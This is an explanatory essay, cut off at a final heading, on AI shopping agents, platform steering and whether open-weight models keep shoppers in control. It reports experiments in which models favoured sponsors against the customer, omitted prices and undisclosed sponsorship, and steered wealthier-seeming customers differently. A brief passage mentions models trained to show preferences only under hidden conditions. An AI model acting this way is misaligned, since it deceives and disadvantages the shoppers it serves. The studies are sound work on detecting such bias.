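# Open-weight models as a check on platform control of AI shopping agents

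## What is an AI shopping agent, and who controls it?

An AI shopping agent is software that searches for, compares, negotiates for or buys goods on a consumer's behalf. Its core is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which other software connects to a web browser, a memory and a means of payment. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, launched an agent called Muse in September 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave its agents a wallet in November. Amazon, Walmart and Home Depot run assistants for their own customers, as Wahba reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026).

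Most of the companies behind these agents also earn money from sellers, advertising or transactions, so they have an interest in which product the agent picks. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argued for agents that answer only to the user, and thought that models anyone can download and run were probably essential to building them. They also considered the opposing view that large platforms have more data, more engineers and better security practices, and that shoppers may be better off with the platforms' agents. How much a downloadable model can change who controls an agent depends first on how much of the agent the model makes up.

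### One purchase, layer by layer

A shopper might ask an agent to buy the best wireless headphones under $150 that are comfortable to wear with glasses.

The request first goes to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. The harness adds standing instructions from the agent's operator and whatever the agent has on file about the shopper, such as a delivery address or an old complaint about tight headbands, and sends it all to the model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which were fixed by training. It uses the text it receives to compute the next step, such as a search for over-ear headphones. The harness runs the search and returns the results, and the loop repeats as the agent opens a product page, reads the reviews, rejects a pair at $179 and puts a pair at $139 in the cart. Because the model works only on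 what the harness gives it, a rule in the harness to list partner shops first can change the purchase without changing any weights.

The host is whoever runs the computers that do this work. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine, in effect a walled-off computer, in Meta's cloud. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) adds that the machine has its own browser and that users decide how much access the agent gets. The machine also stores personal data, including the credentials for every service a person connects. A second program on the machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta says it keeps conversations and stored data out of its advertising systems, and that users can delete particular memories and opt out of having their interactions used to train its models.

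Agents reach a shop in one of two ways. Some use a commerce protocol, such as OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol or Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, under which the shop provides a checkout directly to the agent. Others, including Muse, use the shop's ordinary web pages and fill in forms as a person would. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention firm's merchant network, reports that the share of agent-placed orders made through ordinary pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7 to 80% in the week of November 23, after Muse had arrived. A shop can refuse agents on either route, and Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

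The last step is payment, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes how it works for OpenAI's agents. The shopper adds a card once. When the headphones are in the cart, the shopper reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what the shopper authorised. The card network then provides a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real number. The shop keeps control of pricing, delivery and returns. Muse pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. If a shop does not accept Link, the wallet issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase. Another standard, the Agent Payments Protocol, uses digitally signed statements of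 what the agent may do, one each for the intent, the cart and the payment. LaMontagne's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* explains that these statements can be revoked.

For an agent like these, with a closed model on a company's own servers, control is divided roughly as follows.

| Layer | Who can change it | Who can see into it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Its maker | Its maker; everyone else sees only the output | Its maker |
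| Harness | The agent's operator | The operator; the user sees what the operator chooses to show, such as Muse's log of actions | The operator; the user can stop a task |
| Host | Whoever runs the computers | The same party, unless encryption shuts it out | The same party |
| Memory and personal data | The operator, and the user within the settings on offer | The operator; the user in part | The operator; the user can disconnect accounts |
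| Access to shops | The shop, and the authors of the protocol | The shop, for its own visits and orders | The shop |
| Payment | Card networks, banks and the wallet company | The same parties; the shop sees a token | The same parties; the user can withhold approval |

Downloadable weights affect only the first of the six rows. A person who has a copy of the model can alter it, test it and keep using it after its maker has lost interest or changed its plans. That person still needs a harness, a computer powerful enough to run the model, a shop willing to deal with the agent and a bank willing to pay.

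The first row does affect the next three, though. A shopper can write a harness for a closed model and keep the memory file at home, but every request about the headphones, including the personal details in it, still goes to servers that the model's maker runs or licenses. With an open-weight model, the shopper can control the harness, the host and the memory. But a platform can also run an open-weight model in its own harness on its own machines, which leaves the shopper as dependent as before.

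### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "open." An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download and run. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so others can study how it was made and rebuild it. Closed models, such as Claude and GPT, stay on computers that their makers run or license, and customers send requests to them.

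Most well-known "open" models are open-weight only. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable releases, and none of them describes its training data fully enough for others to build a similar system. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source AI, requires such a description.

Makers have reasons to withhold their training data. Much of it is other people's copyrighted text, and publishing it, or even a detailed list of it, would help anyone who wanted to sue. How a laboratory chooses and cleans its data also accounts for much of the difference between its model and others. Releasing the weights reveals much less, because they contain no list of the texts and no record of how the maker chose and cleaned them. Some developers do release everything. The research institute Ai2 publishes weights, data and code for its OLMo models, and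 a Swiss public consortium has done the same for a national model. NVIDIA releases a good part of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all of it.

Someone with the weights can run the headphone buyer's request a thousand times and count how often the model picks a certain brand. But without the training data, it is much harder to find out what in the training produced that preference.

Weights also come with a licence. Some licences, like DeepSeek's, let people use, modify and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. Others add more conditions. By Lambert's account, the licence for Meta's downloadable model, Muse Spark Open, includes an acceptable-use policy and a "Built with Muse" label, and requires a separate agreement from companies that run the model as a service above a $20 million threshold. A household would never meet that threshold, but a firm hosting agents for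 millions of shoppers might. People who download Muse Spark Open get only the model. Meta keeps the rest of the Muse agent, including the Sentinel, the virtual machine, the stored memories and the arrangement with Link.

### Three types of agent

Kapoor and colleagues classify agents by whom they serve. They distinguish intermediaries that represent one side, as a lawyer does, from those that go back and forth between two, as a matchmaker does. They describe digital platforms as go-betweens that look after their own interests and set the terms on which buyers and sellers can meet. A platform agent is the same kind of go-between. An established platform company, or one that hopes to become a platform, controls it and designs it to act in the company's interest. An agent advocate is a representative, like a lawyer.

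Their appendix illustrates the range with three invented products. "Amazon Alexa Pro", the platform agent, records every interaction, puts Amazon's services and sponsored products first, and makes it hard to leave. "Banana Intelligence Plus", a device maker's hardware-ecosystem agent, collects data mainly to improve the product. It treats outside sellers fairly but slightly favours the company's own services, because its purpose is to sell more devices. "Open Assistant", the agent advocate, is fully open-source, runs on the user's own machine, deals with any shop without bias and moves easily between devices.

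LaMontagne makes much the same distinction with a second pair of terms, taken from *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper by an MIT research group. The shop or platform lends out "bowling-shoe" agents, while the user controls "bring-your-own" agents and carries them from shop to shop. *The Coasean Singularity?* expresses less confidence than Kapoor and colleagues that people will want bring-your-own agents, since users would have to configure and manage them, and some retailers' systems might not work with them.

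Real products rarely match a type on every layer. The shops' own assistants come closest to the platform end. According to Wahba, Walmart has reported that users of its assistant, Sparky, spend 35% more per order than its average customer. The difference could reflect the assistant's influence or the habits of the people who choose to use it.

Muse belongs near that end too, because Meta, which depends on advertising revenue, supplies its model, harness and host. Muse's data rules look more like those of the hardware-ecosystem type, though, if Meta follows them. In September Meta also promised to release a version later in 2026 that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. That would prevent Meta from seeing into the host and the memory, but Meta would still write the harness and train the model.

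ChatGPT is harder to place. OpenAI has no shop of its own to favour, and with the new wallet the customer deals directly with the seller, but Kapoor and colleagues had already counted OpenAI among the companies that want to become platforms. Allowance, a small app described by the investment firm Activant Capital, is closer to the advocate end. Its users set limits on price, merchant and time for agents that can buy from any website, and the app logs every purchase. This gives shoppers more control over payment, but does not by itself ensure that the model or the harness serves their interests.

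### How many people use them

Many people now ask AI what to buy. In July 2026, 48% of online shoppers did so before a purchase, according to PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (2026). Wahba reports that by late November 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, though only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. Other counts are lower. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI. In a Bank of America survey, 72% of Americans had no plans to use it for holiday shopping, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*. Much of the variation is probably due to differences in the survey questions. The 54% figure includes people who had used AI for only one shopping task, and some of the people Bank of America surveyed wanted to keep gift-giving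 personal.

On Black Friday, more than half of shoppers used AI to choose products, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, according to Manic (2026) in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*. Agent-placed orders are growing very quickly from a very small base. Between November 26 and 30, Forter recorded 197 times as many as in the 2025 peak season. These orders averaged $218, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly.

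Limited availability explains part of the gap. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), only Pro subscribers in the United States can use the wallet. The agents' unreliability explains some more. Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, Wahba writes. Many shoppers also want to make the final decision themselves. Jarboe's *Shoppers Let AI Shop But Want The Final Say, Data Shows* (2026) reports that most of the 1,000 holiday shoppers in a Samsung Ads survey wanted to review purchases that AI had helped with. OpenAI expects users to later delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

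Agents place few orders, and almost all of those come from large companies' products. In the last week of November, Muse accounted for 53% of agent orders on Forter's network, xAI's Grok for 19% and ChatGPT for 18%. ChatGPT Agent and Google's agent brought the total for four companies to 94%. Forter counts only the agents it recognises, so it might miss some that people run at home on open-weight models, but nothing suggests that there are many.

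For now, these companies mostly influence the choice of product. The person who approves the $139 headphones with a fingerprint sees the price, the shop and the total, but may never have seen the pairs the agent left out.

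## How can the company behind an agent steer what a shopper buys?

A company steers a shopper when it moves their choice towards what makes the company money instead of what suits the shopper. It can do this without saying anything false. In the headphone purchase, the shopper could approve a real product at its real price even though the company had left a better $120 pair out of the search, listed it below worse ones, described it without enthusiasm, or made it slower to buy.

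### Why a company would steer

A company's motive to steer shoppers depends on how its agent earns money. Amazon and Walmart sell their own goods and charge other sellers for advertising, so their assistants can raise revenue by favouring their own goods or advertised ones. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended the ads in AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and these reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. Meta also depends on advertising, although it has promised not to use Muse's data for it.

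Subscriptions give an operator less reason to favour a particular seller, but few people pay for one. Anthropic's Claude has the highest share of paying users among AI assistants, at 13%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end*.

Online shops had reason to favour their own products before agents existed. In 2023 Farronato and colleagues found that Amazon ranked its own brands above comparable products in its search results, which Kapoor and colleagues cite as an example of platforms favouring themselves. A shopper who suspects such a ranking can scroll further or look at another site. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to check less as they hand the whole search to an agent, which would give platforms more control over the market. A platform could then favour its own products, its advertisers or sellers who share revenue with it, and could design its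 systems to work best with its own agent.

They also expect three harms. Surveillance would become more dangerous, because an agent could know its user as well as a close friend does and act on that knowledge, while today's targeted ads rest on statistical guesses that most people ignore. Platforms would have more control over attention, since an agent that browses for someone decides what that person sees and how it is presented, and could gradually change their tastes by approving of some choices and disapproving of others. Companies could also make and enforce private rules by building agents that block an action before the user can take it. These are predictions from a position paper, and experiments have since tested parts of them, mostly the parts about products and sellers.

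### What the agent finds, and in what order

The operator decides which shops an agent searches and which listings come back. If a pair of headphones is missing from the results, the agent cannot choose it and the shopper is unlikely to notice. The order of the remaining listings can also affect which one the agent chooses.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a product's presentation affects an agent's choice. It uses ACES, a mock online shop that shows an agent a page of eight products and asks it to choose one. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, as well as tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", so a consistent difference in choices must come from the feature and not from the quality of the product. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

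Each product's score, estimated from the agent's choices, is the sum of separate effects for its position, tags, price, rating and number of reviews. The chance that the agent picks a product is proportional to *e* raised to its score. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of selection by e^1.224, or about 3.4. The table applies the same calculation to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

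| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the second row to the top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" tag | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Price rises by 10% | 9% | 9% | 8% |

The agents preferred cheaper and better-rated products. But for Claude Sonnet 4, placing a product in the top row helped it as much as halving its price, and the tag that helped most is one that the shop itself awards. The "Sponsored" tag made agents slightly less likely to choose a product. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller who pays for a place in the top row would still gain far more from the position than they would lose from the label. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the label would cancel about three quarters of the gain.

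Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to ignore a product's position weakened the effect of position but did not remove it. Position and tags also affected the agents' choices when they received a plain list of product data, which is closer to what a commerce protocol delivers. In a poster from the same project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report that sponsored tags and platform endorsements had effects in the same directions in tests that included the newer models Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview.

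Different models also produced different bestsellers from the same page, and some products sold almost nothing. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version during the research, market shares shifted sharply, and the model's bias against the top row became a bias towards it. An operator can therefore redistribute sales among sellers by updating a model, even unintentionally.

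ACES is a simplified shop. Its agents did not read reviews, scroll through further pages or know anything about the customer. The researchers also controlled the page themselves, so the results show that agents respond to features of the page that a platform controls, but give no evidence that a platform has used those features against shoppers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how a platform might do so unintentionally. The platform sells its best positions to the highest bidders, agents favour those positions, and those bidders win sales even if nobody at the platform knows about the bias.

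Later studies suggest that the size of the position effect depends on the agent's settings. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an agent chose the first-listed option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else separated the products. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people did, and rank had less influence on which ones they opened. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models were set to low reasoning effort, meaning they did little intermediate work before answering. The operator usually chooses that setting, and higher effort uses more computing.

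In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) let agents shop from search to purchase in nine mock marketplaces. Each of the 52 main tasks had about 70 products, exactly one of which best met the customer's request. The agents did each task with and without steering by the marketplace. The products and prices stayed the same, but steering added eight practices common in online shops, including sponsored placement, biased ranking, costs revealed late and urgent messages.

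Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without steering and 17.3% with it. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. On the general retail site, sponsored placement alone reduced Sol's success rate from 100% to 63.3%, and all eight steering practices together reduced it to 51.7%. Greater visibility explained only part of the advantage of sponsored placement. In a separate test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48.

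Higher reasoning effort raised Sol's success on the retail site to 90.0% with steering on. But high effort did not help when 2,112 products were spread over 88 pages. Sol found the best product in 90% of runs without steering, but in none of the 50 runs with steering, because it stopped at the first page each time. The researchers then wrote a harness that made the agent fix the terms of the customer's request before browsing and check its decision before paying, which raised Sol's success from zero to 80%. With the same approach, Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model, reached only 4.2% on the standard tasks, so a good harness cannot fully make up for a weaker model.

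In these tests, the marketplace was steering someone else's agent. When a marketplace also provides the agent, it controls both the page and the agent's harness, and it has little reason to add checks that counteract its own sponsored placements.

### What the agent says

An operator can also tell the model to promote a seller. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as the assistant on a flight-booking site. The standing instructions included a suggestion to prioritise a few sponsoring airlines. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

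Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. When the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended it less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every case, often above 90% of the time. So even an operator that wants its agent to serve the customer has to test whether it does.

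Open-weight models were about as likely to favor the company over the customer. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test with ten of them and got sponsored recommendations in 46.9% of trials on average, compared with 53.0% for two older OpenAI models. Individual open-weight models ranged from 17% to 81%. In another test, the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders, and the customer described being in financial distress. The open-weight models named such lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

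The exact rates in these experiments deserve some caution. Maier and colleagues first measured a sponsored rate of only 4.7% because the model that classified the answers reached its length limit before giving a verdict. After they corrected this and other errors, their rate for GPT-3.5 broadly matched the original, but their rate for GPT-4o was well below it. Some of the models are also several generations old. As with ACES, researchers wrote the instructions, so the experiments show how readily a model follows instructions to favor a sponsor, but not how often companies give such instructions.

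People are easy to persuade in this way. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a Kindle book to keep. A random fifth of the catalogue was sponsored, so random choices would have been sponsored books 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page and others talked to one of five models, two of them open-weight.

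| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| High positions in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First places in the chatbot's list, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

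Position alone had little effect on what these readers chose but a large effect on what the agents in ACES chose. A company would therefore do better to use conversation to steer a person who makes the final choice, and ranking to steer an agent that chooses alone. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

The books were free, so the readers had little at stake. But persuasion did not make them much less attached to their choices. When Salvi and colleagues offered readers a dollar for their book, those in the persuasion groups kept it about as often as the others. After readers learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points.

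An assistant can influence a choice through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to examine an assistant that asks mostly about the features a sponsored product does well on. The headphone buyer might get three questions about noise cancellation and none about glasses. Even a recommender with no information about sponsors could then follow the answers faithfully and pick the wrong pair.

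The products an assistant shows for comparison can also affect what a shopper buys. According to *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), an assistant can rank the best option correctly and still cause a harmful switch by displaying a particular alternative beside that option. This particular distortion disappears when the agent makes the choice itself, because the shopper no longer compares the two.

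### Checkout, memory and the cost of leaving

The operator can intervene even when the shopper already knows what to buy. In a second experiment by Wu and colleagues, the customer asked to book with a named airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of trials, and Grok 4.1 did so in all of them. The responses contained no false information about either flight, but those that mentioned the sponsored option left out its price in 21% of cases on average and did not disclose the sponsorship in 65%.

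Costs that appear late can mislead an agent too. Li and colleagues had one shop show a product's basic price in the search results, but reveal the price of the version the customer needed only on the product page. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model than Sol, bought that product in 35 of 60 runs although a better one was available. An agent's operator can also steer shoppers by choosing which shops can use its built-in checkout. If buying one pair of headphones takes only a fingerprint and buying another requires a new account on an unfamiliar site, many shoppers will choose the first.

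An operator can use what the agent remembers about shoppers to decide whom to steer. Wu and colleagues gave the models details that suggested whether the customer was well off. On average, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64.1% of the customers who seemed privileged and 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged, without being instructed to make that distinction.

Sellers can learn about a shopper even from an agent that is trying to help the shopper. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a buying agent a description of a customer shopping for wireless headphones, such as a consultant who takes long flights. Each description implied a maximum price between $50 and $500. After the agent talked with a seller's agent for up to four turns, another model estimated the maximum from the conversation. Its estimates rose by about a dollar for every dollar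 increase in the intended maximum and were off by $48 on average.

When the agent had a secret budget and no description, the estimates rose by only 21 cents per dollar. Removing personal details from the finished conversations made little difference, because the agent's questions and hesitations still revealed what kind of customer it represented. Alavi and Nozari therefore doubt that a privacy instruction can solve the problem. They suggest using an anonymising intermediary or rotating profiles, though this would make the service somewhat less personal.

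A platform that also stores the agent's memory may already have a record of the shopper's purchases, complaints and income, which an independent shop would have to infer from a conversation. Whether the platform uses this information to set prices or choose offers depends on its own rules and on the law, and the shopper has little way to check.

The same memory makes it harder for a shopper to switch agents. Kapoor and colleagues expect an agent that has learned about someone for years to give much better service than a new one. A shopper who switched would lose the old agent's record of the tight headbands, for example. This loss grows with use, so a company can steer a long-standing customer somewhat further before switching becomes worthwhile.

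### Can competition, reputation and disclosure prevent steering?

Companies also have reasons not to steer shoppers. A shopper who repeatedly gets poor headphones can try another assistant, a newspaper can expose a biased assistant, and regulators can punish hidden advertising.

General assistants face real competition. At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market, its first share below half, while Gemini had 27.7% and Claude about 10.3%, according to Nolan. *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Smith School, reports that all three were growing but warns that they may not coexist so easily once growth slows and capital becomes scarce. Purchases by agents are more concentrated. Muse alone placed about half of those that Forter recorded in late November.

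Competition limits steering only if shoppers can tell which assistant serves them better. That is fairly easy when an assistant picks the wrong size or a broken product, but much harder when it picks headphones that cost $30 more than an equally good pair the shopper never saw. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which competing platforms that learned from their users did not necessarily give them what was best for them.

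Reputation has the same weakness. In the book experiment, fewer than one in four people noticed any bias when the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and people rated the chatbots above the search page. Fear of exposure might still help a little by pushing companies to hide their chatbots' intent, since the chatbots that hid it persuaded fewer people. But even those chatbots sold sponsored books at almost twice the rate of the search page.

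Even the company may not know how much harm its assistant does. Platforms usually test a change by comparing how many customers buy with and without it. *TourMart* (2026), a study of travel agents, points out that this test gives the same result whether a new message helped people find a better trip or pushed them towards one with a higher commission. There are internal rules against favouring high-commission offers, but outsiders cannot audit them.

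US law covers some of this steering. The Federal Trade Commission treats it as deceptive to present a ranking as objective when payment determines the order, and Wu and colleagues argue that many of the replies they collected could break such rules. Rules like this would do most against hidden sponsorship and less once the sponsorship is visible. With a warning and labels, 55.5% of readers still chose a sponsored book, and the drop from 61.2% was not statistically significant. Labels also don't cover every form of steering. A shop that ranks its own brand first has no outside sponsor to name, and an assistant that never asks about glasses has shown no advertisement to label.

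Shoppers have one simple defence. Maier and colleagues added a request of about two dozen words, asking the assistant for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models. Few people will think to ask, but a harness that works for the shopper could add the request every time. The request worked in this test because the model already had the cheaper flight among its options, but a table can't include a product that the operator's search never returned.

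## Why would open weights keep the shopper in control?

A shopper who wants every suitable pair of headphones in the comparison needs an agent whose operator has no reason to leave any out. A small firm could build one today by writing its own harness and sending each request to a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Kapoor and colleagues agree that this could work, but call it "too fragile a foundation for the future of the digital economy". They consider open-weight models "likely essential". Their argument, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, has roughly five steps:

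1. An agent that calls a closed model depends on the model's maker, which can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it.
2. Nobody can withdraw a copy of the weights that someone has already downloaded.
3. Whoever holds the copy can write its instructions, retrain it and choose the computers it runs on.
4. Small firms can therefore build agent advocates without a platform's permission, so shoppers don't have to build their own.
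5. Once shoppers can leave for an advocate, closed platforms have a reason to treat all their users better, including those who stay.

Kapoor and colleagues want open weights because a closed model's maker may reverse its strategy, and because users need "real guarantees" that an agent acts only for them.

The risk of a reversal is hard to dispute, and a maker can also cause trouble unintentionally. Google's update to Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, shifted sales between products in the ACES tests. A firm that had built its agent on the earlier version would have had to accept the change, whereas a firm with its own copy of a model decides when to replace it. It still depends on someone to release a better one.

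### Objections and replies

Kapoor and colleagues assume that few people will build their own agents. Their argument holds as long as some small firms build agents for everyone else, but most shoppers would still have to trust a company.

They answer the objection that shoppers may be better off with platform agents by saying that even some of the harms they predict would justify moving as far towards advocates as is feasible, "subject to appropriate safety standards". Shoppers would gain from this only if steering harms them more than a less polished or less secure agent would, and the position paper measures neither.

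Another objection is that advocates are not feasible. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an agent is loyal, and earlier attempts to reduce the platforms' control have mostly failed. Kapoor and colleagues answer that agents have an advantage over those attempts. A new social network is useless until a person's friends join it, but an agent can collect posts from several existing networks or link users of different messaging services. This advantage is even greater in shopping, since an agent that finds better headphones is useful to its owner even if nobody else uses an agent.

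Finally, advocates would do little about fraud or collusion between agents. Kapoor and colleagues concede this, but call advocates a "pareto improvement" on the default if suitable safety rules support them. Taken literally, that is too strong. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, but platforms would lose revenue, and so would sellers who now pay for prominence.

### Can a downloaded model have preferences of its own?

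Open weights are less convincing as a guarantee that an agent will act in the shopper's interest. People can copy the weights, but they can't tell from billions of numbers which headphones the model will favour. The practical way to find out is to run the model and record what it picks.

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, tested 102 models on 42 kinds of brand. The models most often said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but they most often chose Brooks when asked to recommend some and then pick one. The top brand differed between the two questions in 26 of the 42 categories, changing from Walmart to Aldi and from Chrome to Firefox, for example.

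Parikh then looked for the source of these preferences in three models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Most of the change appeared during preference training, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to write answers like the one a judge rated higher. This stage made the models more likely to pick the commonly recommended brand over the commonly named one, by 24 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B, 16 for OLMo 3.1 32B and 11 for Tulu 3 8B.

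The training data hardly mentioned these brands. Parikh searched OLMo 3's 260,000 answer pairs for advice requests in the 26 categories and found the recommended brand in three of the preferred answers and one of the rejected ones. The effect also went beyond brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B picked pesto 5% of the time before any of this later training and 67% of the time after preference training. So even someone who read the full training data, which most makers of open-weight models withhold, could fail to predict the preference.

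Some of the preference may come from the model that rated answers for the training. For Tulu 3, this was OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o, which rated answers from 22 models. Where GPT-4o's favourite brand differed from the one Tulu favoured before preference training, the training moved Tulu 8 points towards GPT-4o's favourite, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14. The estimate is rough because Parikh had to use a newer release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers, and because all three models come from the same laboratory. But it suggests that a downloadable model can pick up some of its brand preferences from a closed model that its users were trying to avoid.

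These preferences do not look like paid placement. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did. Anthropic's models, however, recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, while other companies' models recommended it in 15%. Parikh's questions were short and contained nothing about the customer, so a real shopping request might produce different picks.

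### What a swap test can detect

A swap test measures how much a brand name matters by swapping names while keeping everything else the same. Suppose a page lists two pairs of headphones, one from brand A and one from brand B, with the same price, rating and description. The tester runs the request many times with A listed first, then swaps the names and runs it again.

If the model picks A in 80% of runs when A comes first and in 60% when it comes second, it picks A 70% of the time on average. A model with no brand preference would average 50%, so this one leans towards A by 20 points. The difference between 80% and 60% comes from A's position on the page. With 200 runs the margin of error is about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a 20-point lean. Detecting a 2-point lean would take at least 2,400 runs.

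*The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) reports a larger version that used real product pages from the Italian market. Four models ranked five pages for each of 24 shopping questions, and the researchers changed only the names on one page. One of the models, DeepSeek V3.2, has open weights.

The page had an average rank of 3.21 with its true brand and product name. It fell 0.44 places to 3.65 when both names were invented, and all four models ranked it lower. Inventing only the product name lowered it by 0.14 places, so most of the loss came from the brand. When the page carried the name of a different real brand, a famous one did no better than a less known one. The models therefore seemed to penalise unfamiliar names, which is a problem for a new headphone maker with a good product. Rewriting the page more persuasively, without changing any facts, raised it only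 about 0.02 places.

The effect on a shopper may be small, though. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found that well-known brands won almost every time when products were otherwise identical, but lost this advantage as soon as the products differed in quality. A swap test with identical products therefore shows brand preference at its strongest. In practice, the preference would matter most when products are nearly equal, which is when a wrong choice harms the shopper least.

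A swap test can also miss a preference. When Monaco and colleagues removed all the names from a page and asked the models to guess the brand, the models were right 38% of the time. A model that recognises a product from its description may still favour it under another name. Swapping names also doesn't reveal a preference for a feature, so a model that overvalues noise cancellation would pass. And a maker could train a model to show a preference only in certain conditions, such as in a particular shop or month, which a tester would have to guess.

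The test also misses some steering that happens before the assistant has products to compare, because the tester supplies the products. In a separate part of the study, GPT-5.5 searched the web before answering. For travel questions, 45% of the most popular brands it later mentioned were already in its first search, compared with 7% of the least popular ones. A swap test would miss this, as well as an assistant that asks only about the features a sponsor does well on, as in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*.

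Even when the test finds a preference, it can't show whether the preference is justified. A brand name may stand for years of reliable products, and a shopper may want the agent to take that into account.

A downloaded copy of a model stays the same after it is tested, while the maker of a closed model can change it the next day. The swap test itself doesn't require access to the weights, and three of the four models that Monaco and colleagues tested were closed.

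Someone with a copy of the model can also try to correct problems found in the test. The simplest way is to hide the brand names while the model ranks the products, although this also removes the information that names carry about reliability. Adding details about the shopper may help too. When Monaco and colleagues put a short description of a budget-conscious buyer before the question, the link between a brand's popularity and how often the models mentioned it weakened by about a fifth.

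Retraining is more powerful but less predictable. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers had gotten around the censorship in Chinese open-weight models, so a holder of the weights can undo at least some of what the maker put in. But Parikh's pesto example shows that training can change choices unrelated to the training data, so the holder would need to retest the model.

### What if the advocate becomes a platform?

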